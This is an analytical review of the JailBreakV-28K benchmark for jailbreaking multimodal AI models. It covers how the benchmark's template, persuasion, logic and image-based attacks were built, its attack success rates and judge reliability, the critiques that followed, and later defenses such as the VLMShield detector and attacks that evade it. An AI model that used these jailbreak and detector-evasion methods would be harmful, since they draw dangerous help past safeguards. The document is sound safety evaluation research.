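# The reception of JailBreakV-28K and its SafeBench prize

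## What JailBreakV-28K tested and found in 2024

JailBreakV-28K is a collection of 28,000 test inputs for AI models that accept both images and text. Researchers use it to measure how often these models give harmful help when someone tries to trick them. Five people at Ohio State University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison released it in spring 2024, and the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) accepted the paper that July.

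A model that reads both text and images is usually called a multimodal model. Developers typically build one by taking a text-only language model, called the underlying language model, and adding a component that converts images into a form the language model can process alongside words. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input designed to get around that training. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) define jailbreaking as the search, given a harmful goal, for a prompt whose response a judge marks "true". The judge can be a person but is usually another model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs whose responses the judge marks as harmful, so a lower rate is safer.

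Most earlier work on jailbreaking multimodal models concentrated on the image. In *JailBreakV-28K*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested whether text prompts that jailbreak a text-only model still work after that model is extended to accept images. If they do, each new multimodal model is vulnerable from the start to attacks written for its text-only predecessor. Weidi Luo, then an undergraduate at Ohio State, shares first authorship with Siyuan Ma and Xiaogeng Liu. According to the project's code repository, the benchmark won a $20,000 prize in the Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition in April 2025.

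### Building the 28,000 inputs

JailBreakV-28K started from RedTeam-2K, a set of 2,000 harmful queries that the team sorted under 16 safety policies. They drew the policies from the usage rules of OpenAI and Meta's Llama 2 and from the labels in older datasets. The policies cover malware, fraud and violence, but also advice on managing a medical condition ("health consultation") and campaigning ("political sensitivity"). A little under half of the queries were new, and the rest came from five existing datasets. The team used GPT to rewrite clumsy questions and to generate more where a policy had few, then discarded generated queries that were too close in meaning to existing ones. By the team's measure of similarity, RedTeam-2K is less repetitive than seven comparable datasets, scoring 0.12 against their 0.15 to 0.33.

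Next came the jailbreaks, which Luo and colleagues group into three families:

- "Template" covers 78 ready-made wrappers that people had circulated online, into which one inserts a query. It also covers Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an automated search for strings of characters that weaken a model's refusals.
- "Persuade" rewrites the query using 40 persuasion techniques.
- "Logic" disguises the query through indirect wording or a roundabout line of reasoning.

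Applying these to the 2,000 queries gave 89,940 jailbreak prompts. The team tested each prompt on eight text-only language models, including Llama 2, Vicuna, Mixtral and phi-2. Llama Guard, a Meta model, classified the answers as safe or unsafe. The team then ranked the prompts by how many of the eight models each had jailbroken and kept the top 5,000.

JailBreakV-28K paired each remaining prompt with four images: a blank one, random noise, an ordinary photograph, and a picture that Stable Diffusion generated from the prompt's keywords. This produced 20,000 text transfer attacks, which are jailbreaks written for text-only models and given to a multimodal model with an image.

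The remaining 8,000 inputs are image-based attacks from two published methods. FigStep renders the harmful request as text inside an image. Query-Relevant supplies a picture on the topic of the request, in three versions: a generated scene, typeset words, or both. The team ran both methods on the RedTeam-2K queries and did not filter the resulting attacks for success.

### Results on ten open models

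Luo and colleagues tested ten open multimodal models with roughly 3 to 13 billion parameters, again with Llama Guard as the judge. The average ASR over the whole benchmark was 44%. The table gives each model's overall ASR and the rate for its underlying language model on the 5,000 text prompts with no image. The text transfer column averages the results for the four image types, and the image-based column averages those for the four kinds of image-based attack.

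| Multimodal model | Underlying language model | Language model alone | Text transfer attacks | Image-based attacks | Total ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniLMM-12B | Zephyr-7B | 74.8% | 75.3% | 15.2% | 58.1% |
| InfiMM-Zephyr-7B | Zephyr-7B | 74.8% | 70.8% | 8.2% | 52.9% |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | Llama-7B | 80.5% | 68.1% | 9.2% | 51.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Vicuna-13B | 84.0% | 65.6% | 11.6% | 50.1% |
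| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna-7B | 92.7% | 61.4% | 10.4% | 46.8% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | Vicuna-13B | 84.0% | 55.5% | 19.3% | 45.2% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | InternLM2-7B | 59.7% | 50.5% | 10.5% | 39.1% |
| Bunny-v1 | phi-2 | 50.6% | 47.6% | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Qwen-7B | 38.6% | 41.2% | 14.7% | 33.7% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | Vicuna-7B | 92.7% | 29.1% | 18.1% | 26.0% |

(In at least one row the text-only test used a close relative of the underlying model. For Qwen-VL-Chat it was the newer Qwen1.5.)

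Text attacks succeeded far more often than image-based ones on every model. The highest success rate for any single kind of image-based attack was 30%, for the combined version of Query-Relevant on Qwen-VL-Chat. Across the seven underlying language models, the text prompts alone reached 68.7%.

The choice of accompanying image barely mattered. Averaged over the ten models, text attacks succeeded 54.3% of the time with a photograph, 56.8% with noise, 57.3% with a blank image and 57.6% with a generated picture. (Later researchers turned this sort of result into an objection, which they call visual leakage: text that already gives away the harm leaves the image with nothing to do.)

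Malware queries had the highest average ASR, 57.9%, followed by economic harm at 53.1%. Health consultation had the lowest, near 1%. Models that help with malware more than half the time are unlikely to refuse almost every medical question, so they probably answered and Llama Guard classified the answers as safe.

Luo and colleagues conclude, both in the paper and on the project's website, that text prompts that compromise language models are likely to work on multimodal models too, whichever language model they are built on. They also conclude that the prompts' success does not depend on the image, so developers have to align multimodal models against attacks through text as well as images.

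The first conclusion holds up well for some models and less well for others. Both models built on Zephyr failed at about Zephyr's rate, and Bunny's rate was close to phi-2's. But Vicuna-7B, given the prompts alone, failed on 92.7% of them, while two models built on it, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, failed on 61.4% and 29.1%. Luo and colleagues do not identify what in the added training or in the way these models answer made such a large difference.

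Template attacks carried over from language models to multimodal models much better than persuasion attacks did. Persuasion worked on Vicuna-7B 91.8% of the time but on LLaVA-1.5-7B only 26% to 36% of the time, depending on the image. For Qwen, the success rate fell from 40.1% to single digits.

### What the design builds into the score

The 5,000 text prompts were selected as the strongest one in eighteen jailbreaks, so the 56% text transfer rate is not the rate for a typical jailbreak. The published results also don't include a rate for the 2,000 queries asked without a jailbreak, which would have shown how much of the failure the jailbreaks caused.

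Prompt selection also bears on the 68.7% figure, because four of the seven language models behind it (Vicuna-7B, Llama-7B, Qwen1.5-7B and phi-2) were among the eight that the team had used to pick the prompts. The prompts averaged 72.8% on the three new models (Vicuna-13B, InternLM2 and Zephyr), compared with 65.6% on the four used in selection, so they do carry over to models that were not used to choose them. The test is not perfectly clean, though, because Vicuna-13B is from the same family as Vicuna-7B.

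The comparison between text and images is less well supported. Luo and colleagues write that text-based jailbreaks are more effective than image-based ones, but they had filtered only the text prompts for success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the tester draws from, and the conditions of the attack. Two rates are comparable only if the probabilities behind them are. The paper gives the analogy of a medical trial that compares the two-year survival of patients on a new drug with the three-year survival of patients on the old one. Even if both rates are calculated correctly, they don't show which drug is better. A fair comparison of jailbreaks would also have kept only the best one in eighteen image-based attacks, and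 nobody knows what the result would have been.

The two groups also differ in how their questions are distributed across the policies. RedTeam-2K has about the same number of queries for each of the 16 policies. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the unweighted average of the 16 policy rates is 38.9%, but the model's total is 46.8%, which is only possible if the selected prompts are concentrated in the policies where the model fails most.

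Llama Guard both selected the prompts and scored the results. If it tends to flag some harmless style of answer as harmful, it would have selected more prompts that provoke that style and then counted the answers as successful attacks.

Chao and colleagues tested the reliability of several judges by comparing them with the majority verdict of three human experts on 300 responses. The first Llama Guard, which Luo and colleagues used, agreed with the experts on 72.0% of the responses. It wrongly flagged 9.0% of the harmless responses and missed 60.9% of the harmful ones. Taken at face value, these error rates would mean that the true ASRs are much higher than the reported ones.

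But those error rates cannot apply unchanged to JailBreakV-28K. A judge that misses 60.9% of harmful answers would give an ASR of at most 39.1%, even if every answer were harmful, and the benchmark's average is 44%. Luo and colleagues had given Llama Guard their own list of 16 unsafe categories, which may have led it to flag more answers. The selection step may also have kept the prompts whose harm Llama Guard happened to detect. Both probably contributed, but without human labels for these responses, there is no way to tell whether the 44% is too high or too low, or by how much.

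Later work has not settled how reliable Llama Guard is. In a human check for *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that run over several turns of conversation, Llama Guard made the opposite error and marked many harmless answers as unsafe. But versions of Llama Guard differ a lot. In the test by Chao and colleagues, Llama Guard 2 missed only 10.9% of harmful responses.

Other judges besides Llama Guard have this problem too. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six of them on the same human-labelled answers. On the harder of two datasets, humans had labelled as failures about 35% of the answers that one widely used judge counted as successes, and each such mistake raises the ASR.

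The total attack success rate (ASR) mostly reflects text transfer attacks. These make up 20,000 of the 28,000 inputs, or 71%, and because they succeed much more often than image-based attacks, they account for more than nine in ten successes. Ranking the ten models by total ASR gives exactly the same order as ranking them by text transfer attacks alone. The total can therefore hide a weakness to image-based attacks, which only multimodal models face. InstructBLIP-7B has the lowest total ASR of the ten but is the second most vulnerable to image-based attacks.

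Most of the text prompts belong to the Template family. Luo and colleagues do not give the mix, but it can be estimated roughly from their subtotals. Llama-7B's ASR was 82.3% for Template prompts, 62.3% for Persuade, 54.1% for Logic and 80.5% overall. The overall rate is only 1.8 points below the Template rate, while the Persuade and Logic rates are at least 20 points below it, so those two families together make up at most 1.8/20, or 9%, of the prompts, and Template at least 91%. Adding the figures for Mixtral narrows the estimate to about 7% Persuade and 1.5% Logic. Some of the Template prompts come from the automated search, so the share of fixed, hand-written wrappers may be somewhat smaller.

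JailBreakV-28K's second conclusion, that the image makes no difference, is true of template prompts, which account for most of the average. Persuasion prompts on InstructBLIP-7B succeeded 32.7% of the time with a photograph and 53.5% with random noise, but there are too few persuasion prompts to change the average much.

### Figures that do not agree

Luo and colleagues give 50.5% as the average attack success rate of text transfer attacks, but the 40 cells in their results table average 56.5%. The higher figure must be right, because only it fits the overall result of 44%. Text transfer attacks make up 71% of the inputs, and image-based attacks, which average 13.1%, make up the other 29%. The overall average is therefore 44% if text transfer attacks average 56.5%, but about 40% if they average 50.5%. The average for one model, InternLM-XComposer2, is exactly 50.5%, so someone may have copied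 the wrong number.

In the breakdown by policy, the rows for OmniLMM-12B and Bunny-v1 are identical in all 16 columns. The OmniLMM-12B row is the mistaken one, because its highest value is 51.4% and the model's total, 58.1%, cannot be higher than its result on every topic. Leaving this row out raises the averages for malware and economic harm by less than a percentage point each.

The text transfer rates on the repository's leaderboard also differ from the paper's for five of the ten models, two of them by a wide margin. The leaderboard gives InstructBLIP-7B 46.8%, while the paper's cells average 29.1%, and it gives InternLM-XComposer2 29.3% instead of 50.5%. It also lists a total of 51.0% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, compared with 50.1% in the paper. The paper is the more reliable source because its figures are consistent with each other. Weighting its text and image rates by their shares of the benchmark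 reproduces every total in the paper to within a tenth of a point. The leaderboard's 46.8% would give InstructBLIP-7B a total near 39%, but the leaderboard lists 26%.

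## Early agreement and the objection that text alone decides the score

*Red Teaming GPT-4V*, by Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), reached a similar result about text and images. The team, which shared no members with JailBreakV-28K's, put 1,445 harmful questions to 11 models, using 29 textual jailbreak methods and three visual ones. The team concluded that visual jailbreaks transfer less well than textual ones, and that GPT-4 and its image-reading version, GPT-4V, resist jailbreaks much better than open models do. A workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, accepted the paper in early March 2024, a month before JailBreakV-28K came out.

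They used "transfer" to mean building an attack on one model and trying it on another. AutoDAN, an automated search that produces readable jailbreak text, transferred well. Its prompts built on Llama 2 drew harmful answers from Vicuna-7B 54% of the time, compared with 11% for the same questions without a jailbreak. Images that two other methods had optimized on MiniGPT4 transferred poorly, changing the success rate on four other open multimodal models by less than three percentage points and sometimes lowering it. FigStep, which needs no optimizing, raised the rate on all five open multimodal models, from 9% to 35% on one, but produced one harmful answer in 1,445 on GPT-4V.

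This supports only part of what Luo and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues ran their textual attacks on text-only models and GPT-4, so they didn't test whether a text jailbreak still works after an open language model is extended to accept images. Both teams used Llama Guard as the judge, so its mistakes could have affected both sets of results in the same way.

Chen and colleagues also explain that the optimized images failed on GPT-4V because the harmful question was still in the text, where the model could recognize it and refuse. Later that year, other researchers used the same observation to object to multimodal safety benchmarks in general.

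### Visual leakage

The objection grew out of a surprising training result. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) made LLaVA-1.5-7B much safer without using any images in safety training. They changed only the underlying language model, using unlearning, which makes harmful answers less probable while keeping ordinary answers close to what they were. On a small subset of JailBreakV-28K, the ASR fell from 37.5% to 1.8%. Fine-tuning on other image-text examples from JailBreakV-28K reduced it only to 6.8% and took more than six times as long.

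Chakraborty and colleagues' explanation was that these models turn every input into something the language model can process, so a safer language model also protects against harmful images. Hu, Liu and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *VLSBench* (November 2024, revised 2025). They argued that in most multimodal safety benchmarks, the text already reveals whatever is harmful in the image (visual leakage), so a model can learn to refuse from the text and ignore the image.

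Their definition uses a judge J that labels an input safe or unsafe. A pair of text T and image I has visual leakage if the judge labels the pair unsafe and

J(T, I) = J(T),

meaning that the verdict stays the same when the image is removed. For a whole dataset, R1 is the share of pairs that the judge labels unsafe, and R2 is the share that it labels unsafe both as pairs and as text alone. The difference, R1 − R2, is the share of pairs that are harmful only because of the image.

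Hu and colleagues measured this on about 280 pairs from JailBreakV-28K, using the plain harmful queries rather than the jailbreak prompts. The judge, Llama Guard 3 Vision, labelled 65.36% of the pairs unsafe. It labelled 65.00% unsafe both as pairs and as text alone, a difference of one pair. Three other datasets also had gaps below one percentage point.

One problem with this test is that the judge may hardly use the image. When Hu and colleagues later checked Llama Guard 3 Vision on 100 unsafe answers to questions whose danger was visible only in the picture, it flagged five. A judge that ignored images would give R1 = R2 on any dataset, with or without leakage. Hu and colleagues also don't report R1 and R2 for their own leak-free benchmark, which would have shown whether the measure can distinguish datasets with leakage from those without it.

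Their second run, with GPT-4o as the judge, is better evidence. GPT-4o labelled 89.64% of the JailBreakV-28K pairs unsafe, and 86.07% unsafe both with and without the image. The image therefore changed the label in about ten of the 251 unsafe pairs, or 4%. The leakage is real, but slightly less complete than the first test suggests.

### Training with and without images

If the text reveals the harm, safety training on text alone should be enough to do well on JailBreakV-28K. Hu and colleagues tested this with several kinds of training. Fine-tuning gives the model good answers to imitate, while preference training shows it a better and a worse answer and teaches it to favor the better one. The table shows safety rates, the share of responses the judge marked as safe (100% minus the ASR). The judge was Llama Guard 3 for JailBreakV-28K and GPT-4o for VLSBench, the benchmark Hu and colleagues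 built to avoid leakage.

| Model | Added safety training | JailBreakV-28K, plain queries | JailBreakV-28K, jailbreaks | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 59.29% | 42.85% | 6.60% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Fine-tuning, text only | 98.21% | 93.21% | 13.99% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Fine-tuning, image and text | 97.85% | 66.07% | 21.26% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Preference training, text only | 94.21% | 85.93% | 13.99% |
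| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Preference training, image and text | 98.21% | 96.07% | 27.01% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 92.93% | 84.28% | 13.77% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Fine-tuning, text only | 99.64% | 98.22% | 67.42% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Fine-tuning, image and text | 99.64% | 100% | 78.39% |

On the jailbreaks, text-only fine-tuning raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 42.85% to 93.21%, while fine-tuning on images and text raised it to 66.07%. Preference training with images scored higher than both, at 96.07%, but its lead over text-only fine-tuning is only eight responses out of 280 and could be chance.

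But the two kinds of fine-tuning used different datasets, so the 27-point gap between them can't be attributed to the images alone. The preference training is a cleaner comparison, because Hu and colleagues used the same 30,000 examples twice and removed the images the second time. Without images, the safety rate on the jailbreaks was ten points lower (85.93% instead of 96.07%). The larger LLaVA-1.5-13B showed a similar drop, while Qwen2-VL-7B showed almost none. So images in the training data did help the LLaVA models, even on a benchmark said not to require looking at images.

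Qwen2-VL-7B was already at 84.28% before any added training, which left little room for the methods to differ. (Later tests of this model family belong with the newer models.)

Some of the printed averages do not match the figures they summarize. For LLaVA-1.5-13B after text-only fine-tuning, the two JailBreakV-28K rates are 99.64% and 100%, but the printed average is 95.53%. Hu and colleagues cite that 100% as a case where text-only training beat training with images, which reached 93.21%. If the average is right and the 100% is wrong, the true figure is about 91.4%, and text-only training did worse.

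The starting points also differ between papers. On the small subset, Chakraborty and colleagues measured an ASR of 37.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Hu and colleagues measured 57.15%, probably in part because the two groups used different versions of Llama Guard.

Hu and colleagues also repeated the unlearning method. Their version scored 90.35% on the jailbreaks but zero on two tests of general ability, because the model kept repeating itself. A safety judge is unlikely to mark repetitive nonsense as harmful, so a broken model can score as very safe. The original model may not have had this problem, since Chakraborty and colleagues report that it answered ordinary questions about images as accurately as before unlearning.

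### A benchmark without leakage

VLSBench has 2,241 image-text pairs in which the text is harmless by itself. In one pair, the image shows drugs and syringes, and the text asks about getting fast results with "this equipment". Hu and colleagues had models write harmful questions, then had GPT-4o remove the words that revealed the harm. They generated some of the images and took the rest from existing collections. GPT-4o and human reviewers then discarded pairs that weren't harmful or whose image and text didn't fit together.

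Most models of the time did badly on VLSBench. GPT-4o gave a safe response to 21.43% of the pairs and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 49.78%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 94.74%. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the order of the two fine-tuning methods reversed, with training with images now ahead of text-only training by 21.26% to 13.99%. A developer would therefore pick text-only training based on JailBreakV-28K but training with images based on VLSBench.

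But Qwen2-VL-7B's results weaken the claim that text-only training works because of leakage. Text-only fine-tuning raised its score on VLSBench, which was supposed to have no leakage, from 13.77% to 67.42%. That is more than four-fifths of the gain from fine-tuning with images. At least for this model, Chakraborty and colleagues' explanation fits better. Their finding that unlearning on text cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR from 75.7% to 7.5% also supports it, because the attack puts the harmful object in the image and refers to it only vaguely in the text. Leakage probably explains some of the success of text-only training, but not all of it.

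VLSBench has since become a standard test for harm that only the image reveals. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses it for this purpose.

### How much of JailBreakV-28K the objection covers

The objection is factually correct about the 20,000 text transfer attacks, though "leakage" is an odd word for most of them. The harmful request was in the text from the start, and in three-quarters of these inputs the image is unrelated to it, so the image had no harmful content to leak.

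The 8,000 image-based attacks are different. The text in FigStep is a general instruction that doesn't state the request, so *Transfer Safety Awareness* classes FigStep as safe text with an unsafe image. Hu and colleagues tested the plain queries, which do state the request, so their measurement doesn't apply to the inputs a model receives in these attacks. They also say that leakage is less of a problem in MM-SafetyBench, the benchmark that introduced the Query-Relevant attacks. On its inputs that combine a generated picture with typeset words, LLaVA-1.5-7B's safety rate was 90.89% after fine-tuning with images and 52.85% after fine-tuning on text alone. If the images matter, training with them should give a large advantage like this one.

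Text transfer attacks dominate JailBreakV-28K's total score, so it is very weak evidence of whether a model can judge text and image together. Luo and colleagues appear not to have published a reply. They would have had little to dispute, since their paper argues that text drives these failures and that the image hardly matters. The objection does undermine their broader description of JailBreakV-28K as a comprehensive assessment of multimodal models' robustness.

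Testing only the language model inside a multimodal model could also give a different result, since InstructBLIP-7B failed far less often than its language model, Vicuna-7B, on the same prompts. The text may determine which inputs are harmful without determining how the multimodal model answers them.

Later experiments agree with Luo and colleagues that wording matters, but give less support to their claim that images don't. In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, varying the wording and the image separately while keeping the harmful request fixed. Wording made the biggest difference, but images relevant to the task also made jailbreaks more successful, especially pictures of identity credentials or authorization documents. Luo and colleagues had not tested images that make a request look legitimate.

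Text is also not always the more dangerous way to make a request. When *MSTS* (2025) rewrote 400 image-text prompts as text with the same meaning, the share of unsafe answers from the open model MiniCPM-2.6 fell from 7.3% to 2.5%, while GPT-4o was equally safe either way. *VisualLeakBench* (2026) found the opposite in a small test limited to personal data, where GPT-5.2 disclosed the data in 66.7% of text-only cases and 38.2% of cases with images. Both papers compare the same content in two forms, which JailBreakV-28K does not do.

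Removing harmful words from the text doesn't guarantee a good test either, because the image alone may reveal the correct label. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) audited five other multimodal safety benchmarks and found that images alone predicted the safety labels in all five. It proposes a stricter requirement that the correct label must depend on the image once the text is known, and on the text once the image is known. To meet this requirement, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues combined safe and hazardous scenes with requests to describe the scene or to act on it, so that only acting on a hazardous scene counts as unsafe.

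The audit did not include JailBreakV-28K or VLSBench, but neither could meet this requirement because they have no harmless inputs for comparison. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on both.

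## The SafeBench prize and use by other researchers, 2025–2026

VLSBench had been public for about five months when JailBreakV-28K won its prize in April 2025. The prize came from SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, ran with funding from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. (The creators of FigStep, one of the attacks in JailBreakV-28K, also have a dataset called SafeBench. It has nothing to do with the competition.)

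The Center for AI Safety opened the competition on March 25, 2024 and accepted entries until February 25, 2025. It invited benchmarks in four areas:

- Robustness: keeping systems reliable when someone attacks them or conditions are highly unusual.
- Monitoring: detecting malicious use and discovering what a model can unexpectedly do.
- Alignment: building models that represent and safely pursue human values that are hard to specify.
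- Safety applications: using machine learning to reduce broader risks in how people handle AI systems.

SafeBench received nearly 100 entries, more of them in robustness than in any other area. Three entries won first prizes of $50,000 each, and five, including JailBreakV-28K, won second prizes of $20,000 each, for a total of $250,000.

The four judges were Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, Bo Li of the University of Chicago, Mark Greaves of the research program AI2050, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center. Kolter had co-written the paper that introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, one of the attacks in JailBreakV-28K. The judges' criteria included how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easily others could evaluate the measurements.

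The Center for AI Safety also required entries to separate safety from general capability, so that the competition would not reward work that only made models more capable. This is hard for a jailbreak benchmark. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 just because it can help with weapon design and GPT-2 can't. A weak model can likewise get a low attack success rate because its answers are useless, and JailBreakV-28K has no capability test to detect this.

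SafeBench excluded benchmarks released before the competition opened. Luo and colleagues released their dataset on March 30, 2024, five days after the opening, so it qualified. Their repository dates the prize to April 15, 2025, ten days before the Center's scheduled announcement, probably because winners heard early.

### What the Center said about the benchmark

The Center for AI Safety reports on its winners page that, for the first prizes, the judges emphasized benchmarks that could be applied to frontier models (the most capable available), addressed present-day safety problems, and had large, broad datasets. The first prizes went to Cybench, which sets models hacking tasks; AgentDojo, which tests whether AI agents can be hijacked through the data they read; and BackdoorLLM, which studies hidden triggers that attackers plant in models.

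The Center for AI Safety wrote much less about the second prizes. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #53* credits all five with "innovative approaches" to evaluating specific risks, and the winners page only describes each entry. The description of JailBreakV-28K gives the numbers of text and image attacks and adds: "This large scale shines a light on the challenges introduced by multimodality."

The newsletter's phrase "unique challenges posed by multimodality" is an odd summary of the paper. Luo and colleagues write that the weakness they found in multimodal models "stems from their text-processing capabilities", and in their tests it hardly mattered which image came with the text. A model extended to accept images inherits this weakness from its underlying language model. One could call that a challenge of multimodality, but the weakness isn't unique to multimodal models.

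The 20,000 text attacks that the Center cites in praising the dataset's scale contain only 5,000 different texts, each paired with four images. The other 15,000 items add much less information than 15,000 new texts would.

The Center did not publish its reasons for giving JailBreakV-28K a second prize rather than a first, or for choosing it over the roughly 90 entries that won nothing. Luo and colleagues had tested only small open models, but the Center does not say whether this counted against them. The published criteria cover a benchmark's design and usefulness but do not include checking its reported results, so the prize is not evidence that the paper's figures are right.

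The Center hoped that academic and industry researchers would adopt the winning benchmarks. The US and UK AI safety institutes and Anthropic had already run Cybench on frontier models, but the Center named no comparable users for JailBreakV-28K.

### Surveys, tests and training data

A 2026 survey by Chen, Li and colleagues, *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, lists JailBreakV-28K among the large multimodal collections. It is the largest of the six datasets the survey compares, ahead of SafetyBench with 11,435 multiple-choice questions and MM-SafetyBench with 5,040 image-text inputs. Chen, Li and colleagues recommend combining several benchmarks because they differ in coverage and label quality. They also note that people attacking a model over several turns of conversation find weaknesses that single-turn tests miss, and JailBreakV-28K is a single-turn test.

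The survey suggests that researchers know of the benchmark, but not necessarily that they have read it closely. Its chapter on defenses describes JailBreakV-28K as a method that makes models more resistant through fine-tuning, but Luo and colleagues did not fine-tune any models.

JailBreakV-28K's basic design is typical of its field. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only known risks that the designers defined in advance, and that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, which ignore how serious each failure is. JailBreakV-28K does both, and its ASR gives a harmful answer about malware the same weight as a mildly offensive remark.

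Researchers working on defenses use the dataset in two ways, one of which is testing. *E²AT* (2025) presents a method of adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks during training so that it learns to resist them, and tests the resulting model on JailBreakV-28K and MM-SafetyBench. The training inputs included text altered with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which also produced some of JailBreakV-28K's prompts, so part of the JailBreakV-28K test resembles what the model saw in training.

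*The Safety Reminder* (2025) uses JailBreakV-28K to train its defense, a soft prompt. This is a short sequence of numbers that the model reads alongside the user's input as if it were extra words. Training adjusts these numbers and leaves the model unchanged. The team took 100 jailbreaks from each category of the dataset, had LLaVA-1.5-7B answer them, and used Llama Guard 3 to keep only the cases with harmful answers. This left 227 examples, for which GPT-4o mini wrote safe answers.

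It isn't clear how selective this filter was. If "category" means the benchmark's 16 safety policies, the team started with 1,600 jailbreaks and kept 14%, far below the 46.8% attack success rate that Luo and colleagues measured for the same model. If it means the five attack methods, the team started with 500 and kept 45%, which is much closer to that rate.

The other part of the training set was 1,000 "harmless" examples from VLSafe, a dataset that other researchers use as a collection of explicitly harmful requests. If the 1,000 examples were of that kind, the soft prompt had few truly harmless requests to learn from.

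### VLMShield and the problem of repeated texts

The largest use of JailBreakV-28K for training is in a detector that screens inputs before they reach a multimodal model. In *VLMSHIELD*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) built the detector on CLIP, an older model that converts text and images into lists of numbers. CLIP gives similar lists to a picture and a caption that fits it.

CLIP can read only 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and many jailbreaks are longer. VLMShield therefore cuts the text into overlapping chunks of up to 75 tokens, and CLIP converts each chunk i into a list of 768 numbers, e_i. VLMShield averages these lists, giving each chunk a weight equal to its mean similarity to the others:

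w_i = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ cos(e_i, e_j), summed over all j ≠ i,

where n is the number of chunks and cos is the cosine similarity. This gives more influence to chunks that resemble the rest of the text. VLMShield then adds CLIP's 768 numbers for the image, and a small neural network classifies the combined 1,536 numbers as benign or malicious. The whole check takes 0.34 seconds.

The malicious examples in the training and in-domain test data were 16,000 text attacks and 6,400 image-based attacks, all from JailBreakV-28K. The 22,000 benign examples came from two collections of image captions. On JailBreakV-28K items held out for testing, VLMShield missed 0.00% of text attacks and 0.19% of image-based attacks. Qi and colleagues call this miss rate the ASR, though it counts every attack that gets past the detector, whether or not the model would then give a harmful answer.

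These results are probably too good, because of how the team separated training items from test items. Qi and colleagues describe a plain random split, with 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, and do not mention keeping the four copies of each text together. The paper does not estimate how much overlap this creates, but a simple calculation can. The team took 16,000 of the 20,000 text attacks and trained on 80% of those, so any one item had a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance of being in the training data. Each test item has three other copies of its text. The chance that at least one of them was in the training data is

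1 − 0.36³ ≈ 95%.

The 22,400 items are also exactly 80% of 28,000, so they may be the training portion alone. In that case each copy had an 80% chance of being in the training data, and the overlap rises to 1 − 0.2³ ≈ 99%.

The copies have different images, but the text given to the detector is identical. Even the few test texts without a copy in the training data would mostly share wording with it, since the benchmark has only 78 ready-made wrappers and template attacks dominate its text prompts. A random split has a similar effect on the image-based attacks, because the 8,000 items present 2,000 queries in four forms each. To fix this, the team would have had to put all items with the same text, wrapper or query on the same side of the split.

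Tests on other datasets avoid the repeated copies, although some of these datasets are also related to JailBreakV-28K:

| Test data | Connection to JailBreakV-28K | Malicious inputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV-28K, text attacks | Same dataset | 0.00% |
| JailBreakV-28K, image-based attacks | Same dataset | 0.19% |
| FigStep | One of its two image-based attack methods | 0.00% |
| AdvBench-M | Based on AdvBench, a source of its queries | 0.41% |
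| MM-SafetyBench | Origin of its Query-Relevant attacks | 0.71% |
| VLSafe | None apparent | 1.62% |
| HADES | None apparent | 2.13% |

Qi and colleagues count the last five as out-of-domain (unlike the training data). That label doesn't fit FigStep, because the detector had trained on FigStep attacks. The two datasets with no apparent connection to the training data have the highest miss rates. Overlap may not be the only reason for the difference, since they also found that the HADES attacks the detector missed had changed the image too little to notice. Still, a miss rate of around 2% is a better guide to how VLMShield handles unfamiliar attacks than the 0.00–0.19% on JailBreakV-28K.

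That is still a strong result, since ASTRA, the best competing defense on these two datasets, missed 14.86% of HADES attacks and 8.03% of VLSafe attacks when protecting LLaVA-1.5-13B.

VLMShield may detect only the style of jailbreak datasets rather than harm, because it was trained on jailbreaks and image-captioning data, which differ in much more than harmfulness. Qi and colleagues argue that it has learned the meaning of attacks, because different datasets of the same attack type form nearby clusters in CLIP's embeddings. But their own measure of distance between groups gives 0.906 between text jailbreaks and benign inputs, 0.866 between image-based jailbreaks and benign inputs, and 1.000 between the two kinds of jailbreak. The two kinds of jailbreak are therefore further from each other than either is from benign inputs, so the embeddings reflect the form of an attack at least as strongly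 as its intent.

The detector's false alarms suggest the same thing. On MM-Vet, a test of ordinary abilities, it blocked 3.67% of harmless inputs, including a question about the next step in a tire repair diagram. Qi and colleagues attribute this to procedural language, which also occurs in harmful instructions. They did not test harmless requests inside jailbreak wrappers, which would show directly whether the wrapper alone triggers the detector.

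VLMShield was tested against attackers who know how it works. The most successful method hid one malicious chunk among 99 benign ones. It got past the detector 8.73% of the time, and the model gave a harmful answer to 43.80% of the inputs, for a combined success rate of 3.82%. The VLMShield paper's introduction understates the maximum as 1.41%.

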